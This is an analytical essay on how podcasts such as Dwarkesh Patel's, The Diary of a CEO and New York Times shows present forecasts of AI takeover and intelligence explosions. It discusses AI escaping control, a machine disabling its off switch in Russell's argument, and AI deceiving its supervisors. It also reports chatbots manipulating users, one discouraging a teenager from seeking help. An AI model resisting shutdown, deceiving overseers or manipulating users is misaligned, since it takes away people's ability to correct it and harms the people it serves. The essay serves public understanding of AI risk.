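Erdil and Besiroglu thought the factor would be above 1 for software alone. According to Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, in April 2025 they didn't find an intelligence explosion plausible, because AI also needs more hardware and matching inventions elsewhere in the economy. They still expected the economy to eventually double every year or two. They disagreed with Kokotajlo about whether a data centre could do this by itself or whether the whole world had to change with it.

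Sutton and Sutskever doubted that companies had the right starting point. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, said language models have no real goals and don't learn from what happens to them. Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, thought that making models bigger was bringing smaller gains and that models still generalise much worse than people, so the field needed new ideas. If either of them is right, better language models may not be enough to start the loop.

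Amodei believed it had already started, but slowly. In February 2026 he estimated that coding tools were making work at Anthropic 15 to 20% faster, up from about 5% six months earlier.

By November, Christiano was more alarmed than he had ever been on Patel's show. He now put the risk of AI taking over within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He wanted them to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, Patel explains, China could steal the technology during an intelligence explosion, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

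### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

On 27 November, Patel brought together guests from his two opposing 2025 episodes. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, and Erdil has become a researcher at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel admits that he had expected a debate but that the guests agreed on much more than he thought they would.

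They differed most on the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as about 20%, while Erdil himself said 10 to 20% over the next three years. Erdil described the idea much like the calculation above. With a fixed pool of computing power and roughly fixed data, better AIs use those resources so much more efficiently that the loop runs through many orders of magnitude before it stops. The result might be ten years of progress in six months, a multiplier of 20. He didn't think the evidence justified much confidence that this would happen.

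Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI would probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that misaligned AIs would probably be running things in a couple of years unless the companies slowed down substantially. He thought AI research was slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He expected progress to speed up a lot after that, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear quickly.

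Both men agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge and that even the lower one called for a serious plan, which nobody has. They also thought the United States should stop antagonising China if it might need China to sign a treaty. They are right about the gap, at least for policy, because a government that took a 15% chance of this seriously would do many of the same things as one that believed in a 50% chance.

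Erdil nevertheless thought it was too early to pause. For the episode's subtitle, Patel chose the line that if a pause came now, people "still won't understand what's at stake". In 2023, Patel had similarly suggested to Yudkowsky that they save public support for a stop until GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, so anyone who still wants to wait should say which later event would justify a pause. Kokotajlo has set out his alternative in AI 2040: Plan A, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

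They also disagreed about how AIs would treat people once AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about whether it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. This revived Patel's 2023 argument about human text, now with some evidence to support it, though good behaviour doesn't establish which goals a system has.

Patel says that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. For the same year, Erdil expects AIs that can beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, and AI-controlled robots that can do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. Erdil's predictions will be easy to check, but checking them won't show who is right about takeoff, because Kokotajlo could accept both.

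The end of 2028 will be a better test, but it won't be decisive. If we put Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion by then at 50% and Erdil's at 15%, a listener who starts out trusting them equally should favour Erdil by about 63 to 37 if there has been no explosion, and Kokotajlo by about 77 to 23 if there has been one.

### How the older forecasts have done

It is too early to check any of the superintelligence forecasts, but some smaller predictions can be checked, and Kokotajlo's are the easiest. In April 2025 he guessed that by the end of the year AI agents would mostly have stopped making basic mouse-click errors but wouldn't be able to work alone for long. He thought an agent might just about organise an office party, but would make hilarious mistakes if someone let it run their life. That was roughly right. In December 2025 journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an AI agent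 running their office vending machine into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation.

His multiplier of five by about March 2027 looks too high. The closest measurement comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, whose researchers spent three months inside Anthropic. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel reports that they found progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. This figure isn't quite comparable with the multiplier, because AI was already helping a year earlier. It still suggests that the scenario is ahead of actual progress, though by much less than most critics expected in 2025.

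Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that it was meant to be as plausible as possible while staying detailed, and that a detailed story can be useful even if it is unlikely. It was therefore never a simple prediction. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. By September 2025 his median for AGI had moved to 2029, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, and it has since moved closer again.

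Other guests have changed their minds in the same direction. In 2023, Christiano gave one milestone a 15% chance by 2030, and he now gives a similar but perhaps slightly easier one about a 33% chance by November 2027. Erdil no longer calls an explosion implausible. Kokotajlo reminded Patel that Robin Hanson had bet on AI bringing in less than a billion dollars by 2025, and Patel agreed that Hanson had been too pessimistic about the technology.

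Patel had argued in the same interview that every stage of AI progress had turned out harder than the strongest optimists expected. Alexander replied that the expected date for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was about 2050 in 2020 and had since moved to about 2030. Progress since then has supported Alexander's view. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that even people who expected fast progress didn't expect it to be this fast.

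Patel's question about discoveries was the most striking test. Kokotajlo had said that models would learn to make connections between fields if someone trained them to. Mathematics suits that training unusually well because a computer can check the answers. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems by persistently searching for such connections, and Patel notes that it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the one on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours.

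This changed Patel's forecast. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but he now expects it by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, since companies can measure whether a new method works without knowing why. One of his examples is the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes people could have invented it two years earlier by combining ideas they already had. If many such combinations remain undiscovered, new ideas may not get harder to find as quickly as sceptics think.

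Patel answered his critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One reader, who used AI at work every day, said he saw no sign of such self-improvement. Patel agreed that AI was still worse than people at most jobs and couldn't be his video editor, but said it only had to be good at AI research, which would then improve everything else. Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that finding a measure that AI can't game is most of the problem. Patel suggested measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

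Wu's objection is the better of the two, and Patel only partly answers it. His measures would show whether a model is getting more capable but not whether it is trustworthy, so automated research could easily improve ability faster than safety.

### Does he talk to too few people?

Critics can reasonably say that Patel draws on a small group who share many assumptions. His autumn 2026 guests are an example. He interviewed a METR researcher in *Ajeya Cotra* (1 September 2026) and OpenAI's Noam Brown in *Noam Brown* (17 September 2026). *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), which came between the two, was a panel of people he called "some of the most insightful AI researchers I know". Thomas Larsen, who worked on AI 2027, helped him write parts of the essay in which he shortened his timeline. Patel had also invested in the company that Erdil and Besiroglu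 founded.

An advertisement in the Brown episode invites listeners to an October panel run by the trading firm Jane Street, one of Patel's sponsors, where Kokotajlo and Erdil would discuss the intelligence explosion. Their November conversation therefore partly continued an argument they already knew well.

This affects how much weight the forecasts deserve. When several guests shorten their timelines in the same autumn, a listener should count their agreement as less than several separate pieces of evidence, because they read the same METR report, watched the same mathematical results and talk to each other. It also affects the questions. Patel opened the November conversation by saying that he and Christiano had already explained why superintelligence could come soon, and asked Erdil why he thought it unlikely. Erdil, the more doubtful guest, had to start by defending his view, although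 he put the chance as high as 20%. Mowshowitz, who shares Christiano's concern, remarks that the Christiano episode gave the guest more of a chance than usual to explain his view and deliver an urgent message.

Bankless's hosts aired a wider disagreement on their Limitless feed in June 2025, in a debate between Kokotajlo and Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). Narayanan accepts that AI is powerful, but according to the Limitless Podcast summary, he considers it controllable and expects it to change society slowly, as electricity did. He disputes that a very capable AI would therefore have power over people, which Erdil and Kokotajlo mostly took for granted.

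Patel's guests include skeptics, so the criticism goes too far if it means that he hears only from believers. Sutton rejects the whole approach behind current models, and Andrej Karpathy, another well-known researcher, told Patel that useful AI agents would take about a decade. Patel also asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if their research had doubled in speed. For most of 2025 and 2026, Patel was one of the more prominent people arguing that AI's inability to learn on the job would hold it back.

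Small groups of specialists can also be right, and this one has forecast recent progress better than most outsiders. But that record concerns how quickly AI improves, and it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could overpower governments or would want to. A well-prepared host could add the most by inviting someone who disagrees with the group on those two questions.

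## How do The Diary of a CEO and similar shows present extinction warnings?

Patel's guests argue about how fast AI research can speed itself up. On The Diary of a CEO, Steven Bartlett asks what job a young person should train for, whether his guests regret their life's work, and what ordinary listeners can do. Many listeners came to the show for advice about money, health or success and have never looked for an argument about AI.

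### From success stories to an emergency episode

Bartlett started the show in 2017 to talk about business. Apple Podcasts lists *The Diary Of A CEO with Steven Bartlett* under Business, and his description there promises the "untold dimensions" of the world's most influential people. Keites (2022), in *Forking paths in successful lives*, found that he tended to begin by asking what had happened in a guest's early years to make them who they are. Bartlett believes that most very successful people went through trauma or hardship when they were young.

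In June 2023 Bartlett released an interview with Mo Gawdat about AI as an "emergency episode". Gawdat had been chief business officer of Google X, the company's laboratory for ambitious projects, and had written a book about happiness after the death of his son. He called AI a bigger problem than climate change and suggested that people who didn't have children yet might want to wait. This related the warning to listeners' own families, whereas Yudkowsky had frightened the Bankless hosts about humanity in general. Gawdat returned in August 2025 and predicted up to 15 very bad years, caused mainly by how people would use AI, followed by something close to paradise.

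Bartlett's best-known AI interviews, all released in 2025, were with Geoffrey Hinton (16 June), Tristan Harris (late November), Stuart Russell (4 December) and Yoshua Bengio (18 December). By late August, the Hinton interview had 9.21 million views on YouTube (The Diary Of A CEO, 2025), about 31 times as many as the Bankless episode had received in two and a half years. An unofficial site lists 3.6 million views for the Russell interview (*Stuart Russell*, 2025).

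### What Hinton said and how the show advertised it

Hinton spent about fifty years developing neural networks, mostly while other researchers thought they were a dead end, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. He left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since.

The audio version of his interview is called "I Tried to Warn Them, But We've Already Lost Control!" Video Highlight's *Godfather of AI* preserves a different YouTube title, "They Keep Silencing Me But I'm Trying to Warn Them!" The show notes, in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025), put the most frightening words in capitals. The transcript, The Singju Post's *Godfather of AI* (2025), is much calmer.

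| How the show advertised it | What Hinton told Bartlett |
| --- | --- |
| "We've already lost control" | People may still find a way to build AI that won't want to take over. Superintelligence is probably 10 to 20 years away, and could be 50. |
| Speaking out "got him SILENCED" | Google encouraged him to stay and work on safety. He censored himself because criticising his employer felt wrong. |
| "A real 20% chance" of human extinction | 10 to 20%, which is "just gut" |
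| "Deep REGRET" about helping to create AI | He is sad about it but doesn't feel particularly guilty, because nobody expected such fast progress 40 years ago. |
| He left Google to warn people | He left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire. He chose the date so that he could speak freely at a conference. |

Every change makes the story more dramatic. Some exaggerate things Hinton did say, since 20% is the top of his range and he did want to speak freely. The claim about silencing is wrong, and it misleads listeners about why so little safety work gets done. Hinton's explanation was that safety research doesn't make companies money.

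The video opens with a montage of highlights that begins with careers. Bartlett asks what people should do about their career prospects in a world of superintelligence, and Hinton tells them to train as plumbers. In the full interview, Hinton gives this advice around the middle and again at the very end, after explaining that machines will take a long time to match human hands.

### Misuse and loss of control

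Hinton asked Bartlett to distinguish two kinds of danger. The first is people using AI to do harm, which covers most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. The second is AI becoming much smarter than people and deciding it doesn't need them. He talks mainly about the second because people keep asking him whether it is real.

Banks and governments can defend themselves against criminals, and Hinton has spread his family's savings across three Canadian banks in case a cyberattack brings one down. But he doesn't think any defence would work against a superintelligence that wanted to get rid of people. He said it might release a virus that spread easily and killed slowly, but there were so many possible methods that it wasn't worth speculating about them. Instead, he said, researchers had to make sure it never wanted to get rid of people. He compared today's AI to a cuddly tiger cub that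 could kill its owner in seconds once it grows up.

He had become worried at Google after noticing an advantage that digital minds have over brains. People teach each other through speech, which carries perhaps 10 bits a second. Two copies of a neural network can read different parts of the internet and then average their connection strengths, the numbers that store what they have learned. A large network has about a trillion of these, so the copies share billions of times more information than two people could. And if the hardware is destroyed, anyone who has saved the numbers can run the same network on a new machine.

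This is a good reason to expect AI to overtake people. It doesn't show that an AI would want to take over, and Hinton didn't claim it did. He said nobody knows whether people can build a superintelligence that won't want to hurt them, and that it would be crazy to go extinct because nobody bothered to try.

Bartlett helped most when he made these ideas concrete. He talked about his French bulldog, Pablo, who doesn't know where his owner goes in the morning, and asked whether humans would have to work out how to stop their owner from getting rid of them. Hinton agreed and offered one hopeful example, a baby who is largely in control of its much smarter mother because she can't bear to hear it cry.

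The show notes, which advertise "6 DEADLY THREATS", don't make this distinction. Hinton goes through six threats besides an AI takeover: cyberattacks, new viruses, election manipulation, online echo chambers, autonomous weapons and unemployment. Bartlett spends more than 15 minutes on the first five and the laws that might limit them. The chapter "Restricting AI From Taking Over" lasts less than two minutes, although Hinton also discusses takeover near the beginning and end of the interview.

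### Russell and the gorillas

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard university textbook on AI, told Bartlett about what he calls the gorilla problem. Humans and gorillas share ancestors, but humans became more intelligent, and gorillas now have no say in whether they survive. People cut down forests for their own reasons, without hating gorillas, and the gorillas can't stop them. Russell fears that humanity is about to put itself in the gorillas' position. According to Summify, he also compared the AI race to Russian roulette and asked why AI companies don't take the kind of care that nuclear power station operators do.

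The gorilla comparison explains why being less intelligent is dangerous even when nobody means any harm. But one of the show's chapter headings states it as a law, "The Most Intelligent Species Will Always Rule", and Hinton's example of a mother and baby is a counterexample. People are also designing AI, whereas gorillas didn't design humans, so people have at least some chance to choose AI's goals.

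Russell has worked on that for about a decade. In his book *Human Compatible*, he proposes building machines that aim to give people what they want but are never certain what that is. Suppose such a machine thinks its plan has an 80% chance of benefiting its owner by 10 units and a 20% chance of harming the owner by 20. If it goes ahead without asking, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If it lets the owner look at the plan and switch it off, the owner allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so the average is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The machine therefore does better if it doesn't disable its off switch.

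The advantage disappears if the machine becomes certain that its plan is good, and a machine that thinks its owner makes poor decisions may have a reason to disable the switch. The leading companies also don't build their models this way. Still, the approach is a detailed proposal for solving the problem in the gorilla story, and listeners who heard only that story would miss it.

The show notes for The Diary of a CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025) mention a "radical solution". The episode's title continues "2030 Might Be The Point Of No Return! We've Been Lied To About AI!", but an unofficial site drops the "might" and lists it as "2030 Is The Point Of No Return!"

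The two-hour episode has a short early chapter on building AI that acts in people's interests, but the chapter on whether people can control such systems starts 99 minutes in. Between about 39 and 69 minutes, Bartlett and Russell talk almost entirely about careers, life without work, human-looking robots and universal basic income. The chapter "How Do You Think AI Would Make Us Extinct?" lasts less than two minutes and comes between advice for young people and the problem of having nothing to do.

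### The same title for every subject

Even before his AI interviews, Bartlett's titles usually began with the guest's credentials, followed by a secret, a warning or an instruction. A business title on Apple Podcasts includes the head of Snapchat, the "exact formula" for building a $130 billion company and advice on when to quit a job. A health title includes "The Doctor That Got Banned For Speaking Out" and "We've Been Lied To About Medication!" A year later, the title of Russell's episode used the same line with "AI" in place of "Medication".

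The pattern of presenting guests as outsiders banned by the establishment fits these scientists badly, since Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Russell wrote the standard AI textbook. A later episode with Daniel Kokotajlo is titled "OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks", although Kokotajlo had been criticising OpenAI in public since 2024 and had launched AI 2027 on Patel's show. The Diary Of A CEO did link to both of his scenarios and a reading list on AI risk in the episode notes, so listeners could find the detailed argument.

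The episodes with Harris and Bengio both had titles claiming that the world had two years before everything changed. Harris's title also included a call for protests, and Bengio's included a prediction that certain jobs wouldn't exist in 24 months. Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, began his interview by saying he had become more hopeful about a technical solution. He had recently founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build an AI that explains and predicts the world without pursuing goals, and to use it to block dangerous actions by other systems. This was probably the most newsworthy part of the interview for people who had heard three other warnings since June, but Bartlett's team put the jobs prediction in the title instead.

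Chris Williamson hosts Modern Wisdom, a British self-improvement show that, like The Diary of a CEO, covers psychology, health and success. He called his October 2025 interview with Yudkowsky "Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All". The title is alarming but accurate, because Yudkowsky does believe this and had just co-written a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bartlett's titles are misleading because his guests are less certain than Yudkowsky.

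### Why the conversation returns to jobs

Bartlett asked Hinton questions that a technical interviewer might never have asked, such as what he would tell his children, whether people should save money or move abroad, and how he would feel if his work led to extinction. Bartlett also played a clip in which Elon Musk struggled to recommend careers and admitted that he needed a "deliberate suspension of disbelief" to stay motivated. Hinton said he hadn't come to terms emotionally with what superintelligence might do to his children's future.

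Jobs are the easiest part of the subject to give advice about. Hinton's niece answers complaints for a health service, and a chatbot has cut the time she needs for each letter from 25 minutes to five, so her employer needs a fifth as many people for the same work. Hinton thinks medicine is different because patients would want five times as much care if doctors became five times as efficient. He expects most jobs to be more like his niece's. Listeners can ask whether customers would want much more of their own work if it became cheaper.

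Hinton told Bartlett that ordinary people could do little about the risk of extinction except press governments to make companies work on safety. He compared the problem to climate change, which people won't stop by sorting their rubbish. He also doubted that anyone would slow AI down, because countries and companies are competing.

When an interview covers both job loss and AI takeover, nearly all the practical advice is about job loss, the less serious danger. Becoming a plumber, for example, may protect someone's income but does nothing to prevent a takeover. Bartlett traditionally ends with a question from the previous guest, and in Hinton's interview this reinforced the focus on jobs. Hinton had to name the biggest threat to human happiness, and he chose unemployment, which he thought was more likely than not, while he put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20%.

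### The BBC's investigation of the health episodes

In December 2024, six months before the Hinton interview, the BBC accused Bartlett of letting guests make dangerous medical claims with little or no challenge. Its article *Steven Bartlett sharing harmful health misinformation in Diary of CEO podcast* reviewed the 23 health episodes released between April and November that year. Journalists identified 15 episodes with potentially harmful claims and checked those claims with four medical experts. They counted a claim as harmful if following it could damage someone's health, and found an average of 14 per episode.

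The BBC calculated that average only for episodes that had already raised concern, so it doesn't describe the whole show. If the other eight contained no harmful claims, the average for all 23 would still be high, at about nine.

Thomas Seyfried, a cancer researcher who promotes a low-carbohydrate diet as a treatment, said that radiotherapy and chemotherapy extended patients' lives by only a month or two, and Bartlett didn't react. Cancer survival in Britain has doubled in 50 years, and doctors warn that a restricted diet can make patients very ill. Another guest, the doctor Aseem Malhotra, called Covid vaccines a "net negative for society", although World Health Organization analysis shows they saved many lives. Both men stood by their views.

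Flight Studio, Bartlett's production company, replied that it researches guests thoroughly and offers them freedom of expression, even when the team disagrees with them. It also said the BBC had looked at a small share of almost 400 guests. The London Economic quotes the company's complaint about a "partial narrative" but argues that any presenter should challenge and check what guests say. Flight Studio's objection to the sample is fair, but harmless interviews don't make a false claim about chemotherapy any safer. Britain's broadcasting rules on accuracy don't cover podcasts, so a show faces no penalty for broadcasting a false claim, as Baggs points out in *Steven Bartlett podcast*.

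Bartlett had already defended himself at the end of the Malhotra episode by saying that the truth is usually somewhere in the middle, and that people had once reacted with horror to the suffragettes, Gandhi and Martin Luther King. Hinton, who had been right about neural networks when almost everyone disagreed, later gave him a better rule, which was not to drop an unpopular idea until you have worked out why it is wrong. But he added that an idea that contradicts everybody else usually is wrong.

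### Does Bartlett challenge his AI guests?

Claims in the AI interviews are harder to check than those in the health interviews. Doctors can compare a claim about chemotherapy with decades of patient records, but there are no comparable records for superintelligence. Hinton, Russell and Bengio are also among the most respected researchers in their field, and Hinton openly said he was guessing. A host can't fact-check a 20% chance of extinction, but he can ask how a guest arrived at the number and why other experts disagree.

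Bartlett pressed Hinton at times. He asked how someone who knew so much could have failed to foresee the danger, why the world should worry when it had survived nuclear weapons, and whether AI would create new jobs as earlier machines had. He asked Russell about pulling the plug and about China winning the AI race. Most listeners would raise these questions, so they are worth asking, but the guests had answered them many times before.

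Bartlett did less to examine expert disagreement. Hinton mentioned that LeCun puts the risk below 1% because people will build AI to be obedient, while Yudkowsky is sure it will kill everyone. Bartlett asked which of the two Hinton would bet on. Hinton replied that both were extreme and the answer lay in between, which left a very wide range of estimates open. Bartlett didn't ask why LeCun expected AI to be obedient or what Hinton thought was wrong with LeCun's reasoning.

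Several of Hinton's factual claims also went unchecked:

- **Cyberattacks.** He said they had grown about twelvefold between 2023 and 2024. The number resembles one that the security company SlashNext had published in 2023 for phishing emails alone. Bartlett asked only what phishing was.
- **Viruses.** He said that AI already lets someone without much skill in molecular biology create new viruses cheaply. Experts disagree about this because the laboratory work is still difficult. Bartlett moved on to whether hostile governments might fund such a project.
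- **Profits.** He said twice that the law obliges companies to maximise profits. American law gives directors much more freedom than that, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh profit against a public purpose. Bartlett has run companies for most of his adult life, but he replied that "we almost can't blame the company".

The third mistake, that the law forces executives to put profit first, matters most for the argument about extinction because it would give them an excuse for neglecting safety. Executives do have a choice, and an interviewer with Bartlett's background was well placed to point that out.

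None of this is as bad as letting a guest disparage chemotherapy. Hinton's mistakes are less serious, many other experts share his main warning, and his suggestion to become a plumber probably won't harm listeners. Gawdat's suggestion that people wait a few years to have children deserved much tougher questions, because some who wait will no longer be able to have any.

Bartlett can also be more alarmed than his guests. He told Hinton that a billionaire friend knew the head of one of the biggest AI companies, and that this executive privately expected a dystopia and didn't care about the harm. Bartlett concluded that the executive was lying in public, and said the story was partly why he interviews so many people about AI. He didn't name either man, so listeners couldn't check the story.

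Bartlett's range of AI guests has widened since then. Foley (2026), in *5 highlights from John Lennox on 'Diary of a CEO'*, describes an interview with Lennox, an Oxford mathematician and Christian apologist who is also alarmed by AI and who discussed transhumanism and Christ. Bartlett has hosted enthusiasts too. On the day he recorded the Hinton interview, he had released a debate that included the head of an AI agent company. During the debate, an agent ordered drinks to the studio. He told Hinton that building software with such tools was "amazing and terrifying at the same time".

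Near the end, Bartlett asked Hinton whether he was hopeful, and Hinton said he was agnostic. Bartlett insisted that Hinton must lean one way when he lay in bed at night, as Bartlett did. Hinton said he didn't know. When he was slightly depressed he thought people were "toast", and when he was cheerful he thought they would find a way.

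## How do newspaper podcasts question the same people?

Daniel Kokotajlo gave an interview to the *New York Times* between his appearances on Patel's show and Bartlett's. Yudkowsky and Amodei have been on the paper's podcasts too. The hosts are journalists with less technical knowledge than Fridman or Patel, and their best questions are usually about politics, human nature and who ends up in charge.

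### What a newsroom adds and what it costs

The Times produces several shows that cover AI risk. Ezra Klein and Ross Douthat work for its opinion section and argue for their own views. The Daily, its main news podcast, and Hard Fork, which ended in September 2026, come from the news side.

A newsroom gives a host colleagues who can catch a mistake before listeners hear it. Newton (2026), in *What was Hard Fork?*, recalls that the head of the paper's audio department got up before dawn for months to edit each episode. Klein's show credits its fact-checkers by name. The Times also publishes edited transcripts and corrects errors publicly, and its reputation suffers if it doesn't. A fact-checker would probably have caught LeCun's claim that no country had ever used biological weapons, or Hinton's that the law obliges companies to maximise profits. Fact-checkers can confirm that Kokotajlo worked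 at OpenAI, but they can't settle forecasts, such as whether superintelligence will arrive in 2028.

The main cost is time. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander had about three hours with Patel, while Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo lasts 59 minutes.

Newspaper podcasts also reach a narrower audience. Pew's 2025 survey found that Rogan's news audience leaned heavily to the right, while the news audiences of the Times and National Public Radio (NPR) leaned to the left. Many of their listeners already favour regulating companies, so a guest who wants new laws has less persuading to do, but also less chance of winning over Republicans. Douthat, a conservative, is a partial exception.

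### Klein and Yudkowsky

Klein interviewed Yudkowsky in October 2025, a month after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out. Klein told listeners at the start that he took AI risk seriously but doubted the usual stories about how machines would take over.

To explain that companies grow AI systems without designing their behaviour, Yudkowsky and Klein discussed Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had discouraged him from letting his family see a sign that he needed help, though nobody at OpenAI had decided that it should do that. This real case is much easier to grasp than the hypothetical strawberry example that Yudkowsky gave on Bankless in 2023.

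The sharpest exchange was about evolution. Yudkowsky argued, as he had on Bankless, that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet humans use contraception. Klein replied that more people are alive today than ever before, so judged by the spread of genes, evolution has worked rather well. He added that people shape and correct AI systems, which makes the relationship quite unlike the one between humans and ants. He asked why humans and AI couldn't keep a rough balance, with plenty of problems but no extinction.

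Yudkowsky answered that the link between what you train for and what you get is "weird and twisty", and that ending up slightly off is enough to kill everyone. When Klein asked how, Yudkowsky said that someone who knew only that evolution had trained humans to seek out chemical energy might expect them to love drinking petrol. Instead they love ice cream, and some prefer it with a sweetener that contains no energy. An AI trained to please people could similarly end up wanting something that resembles happy people only as much as sweetener resembles food, and if it were powerful enough, it would produce that instead.

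This explains how a goal can drift, but it doesn't answer the point about population. A better reply would have used Klein's own remark that birth rates are falling. People followed evolution's goal fairly closely while they had no choice, and departed from it once they had reliable contraception. An AI might likewise behave well until it has enough power to do something else. Klein's other point, which Pope had also made, still stands. Developers have more control over a model than evolution had over humans, which is a good reason to doubt Yudkowsky's near certainty.

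Yudkowsky also told Klein why companies won't settle for chatbots, in a passage quoted by holo.mg's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025). He said they are spending $500 billion on data centres so they can charge employers $2,000 a month for systems that replace workers, rather than sell subscriptions at $20 a month. A system that does a whole job has to pursue a goal for days without supervision, so companies have a commercial reason to build the kind of AI he fears most.

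When Klein asked what governments should do, Yudkowsky said they should build an off switch. He wanted them to track the most powerful chips and keep them in data centres under international supervision, so that countries could stop AI development if they later decided to. Politicians could back this without sharing his confidence that everyone will die, so it is easier to win support for than the immediate shutdown he demanded in *Time* in 2023.

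Some listeners who share Yudkowsky's fears thought Klein tried hard to give him a fair hearing but the shorter format left too many steps unexplained. Others blamed Yudkowsky for explaining himself badly. Both complaints are plausible. Fridman gave him more than three hours, and listeners still found his central argument hard to follow.

### What should the government do?

Seven months earlier, Klein had interviewed Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's special adviser on AI. Klein began by saying that people from AI companies and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive. He believed them enough to spend the interview on the consequences. He thought the country was unprepared, partly because nobody knew what preparing would involve.

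Klein asked Buchanan what the White House had planned to do about the people who would lose their jobs, if it had seen AGI coming within a few years. Buchanan said the administration had studied the question and that any answer would have to develop along with the technology. Klein was rightly dissatisfied, because the officials had no policy on the scale of the change they expected.

Klein also asked whether treating AI as a race with China would lead the United States to neglect safety. Buchanan answered with the example of early railways, where accidents were common until companies adopted better brakes, signals and shared standards. Safer trains attracted more passengers and could run faster. He concluded that sensible safety rules can speed up a technology.

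That is a fair reply to people who think any rule slows progress. It has the same limit as LeCun's jet engine comparison, since people lived to learn from the crashes. It also assumes that the safety technology exists. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but reporting tests doesn't make a model safe, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

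In 2023, Klein had proposed a tougher approach. He told 80,000 Hours that "we're going to slow you down" was a weak political position, and that governments should instead require companies to meet a standard before releasing a product. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain why a system does what it does. Since no company could do that, he thought the requirement would effectively rule out the major systems of the time. This is better politics than a pause, because voters readily accept that a product should work properly before it goes on sale. But it leaves a gap in protection against superintelligence, because a rule about release doesn't cover a model that a company uses only internally, which is where Kokotajlo expects the dangerous part of an intelligence explosion to happen.

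### Yudkowsky on Hard Fork

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton had been covering AI longer than most of their competitors. On 16 February 2023, four days before the Bankless episode, Roose published a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The chatbot declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. Newton credits the story with bringing AI safety into the mainstream. As Roose's co-host he is not a neutral judge, but the story certainly reached people who had never heard of Bankless.

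They interviewed Yudkowsky in September 2025, in an episode where they also discussed whether the iPhone's best days were over. The hosts were interested in his influence as well as his argument, and the interview covered how he had changed his mind. As a young man he wanted to build superintelligence as quickly as possible, because he assumed that anything so intelligent would also be good.

Many newcomers to Yudkowsky's work still object that a machine much wiser than people would know better than to kill them. He answers that intelligence helps a system get what it wants but doesn't determine what it wants. He is right that intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness, since many intelligent people are unkind. But to conclude that AI will cause extinction, he also has to argue that training will fail to make the machine kind, which Pope and Klein dispute.

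Yudkowsky wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In a profile Roose published the same day, Yudkowsky said he would call his book a success if it contributed to one, and that anything less would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

### Douthat, Kokotajlo and Amodei

Douthat, a Catholic who often writes about religion, notices the religious side of AI forecasts. He welcomed Kokotajlo to Interesting Times in May 2025 as a "herald of the apocalypse", a phrase that also appears in the episode's title.

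The show notes for *An Interview With the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Interesting Times with Ross Douthat, 2025) open with the question of whether AI is about to take the listener's job, followed by Kokotajlo's view that this should be the least of anyone's worries. Jobs still come first in the interview. The chapters move from employment, at about four minutes, to how AI would make society richer, and then to robot plumbers and electricians. Bartlett also brings up jobs early in his interviews. Both hosts seem to have decided that people will listen more readily to a discussion of extinction if it starts with their livelihoods.

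The discussion of plumbers led to Douthat's best objection, which was that even if software improves overnight, robots that mend pipes need factories, parts and permits, and in America those take years. Kokotajlo answered that superintelligent systems would design the robots and manage the factories far better than people could, and that fear of falling behind China would persuade the government to remove regulatory obstacles. AI 2027 describes a similar course of events, with special economic zones where robots build more robots.

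Douthat raised, in plain English, the same objection that Erdil and Besiroglu had raised on Patel's show. Kokotajlo's answer depends on the government cooperating, which is plausible in an arms race but far from certain, since local opposition has delayed even ordinary data centres. The objection is stronger against rapid economic change than against losing control, because an AI wouldn't need widespread robot labour to deceive the people supervising it.

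Amodei came on the show in February 2026. Douthat wanted to know whether the people who run AI companies are on the side of the human race. He let Amodei describe the cures and economic growth he hopes for before turning to the dangers.

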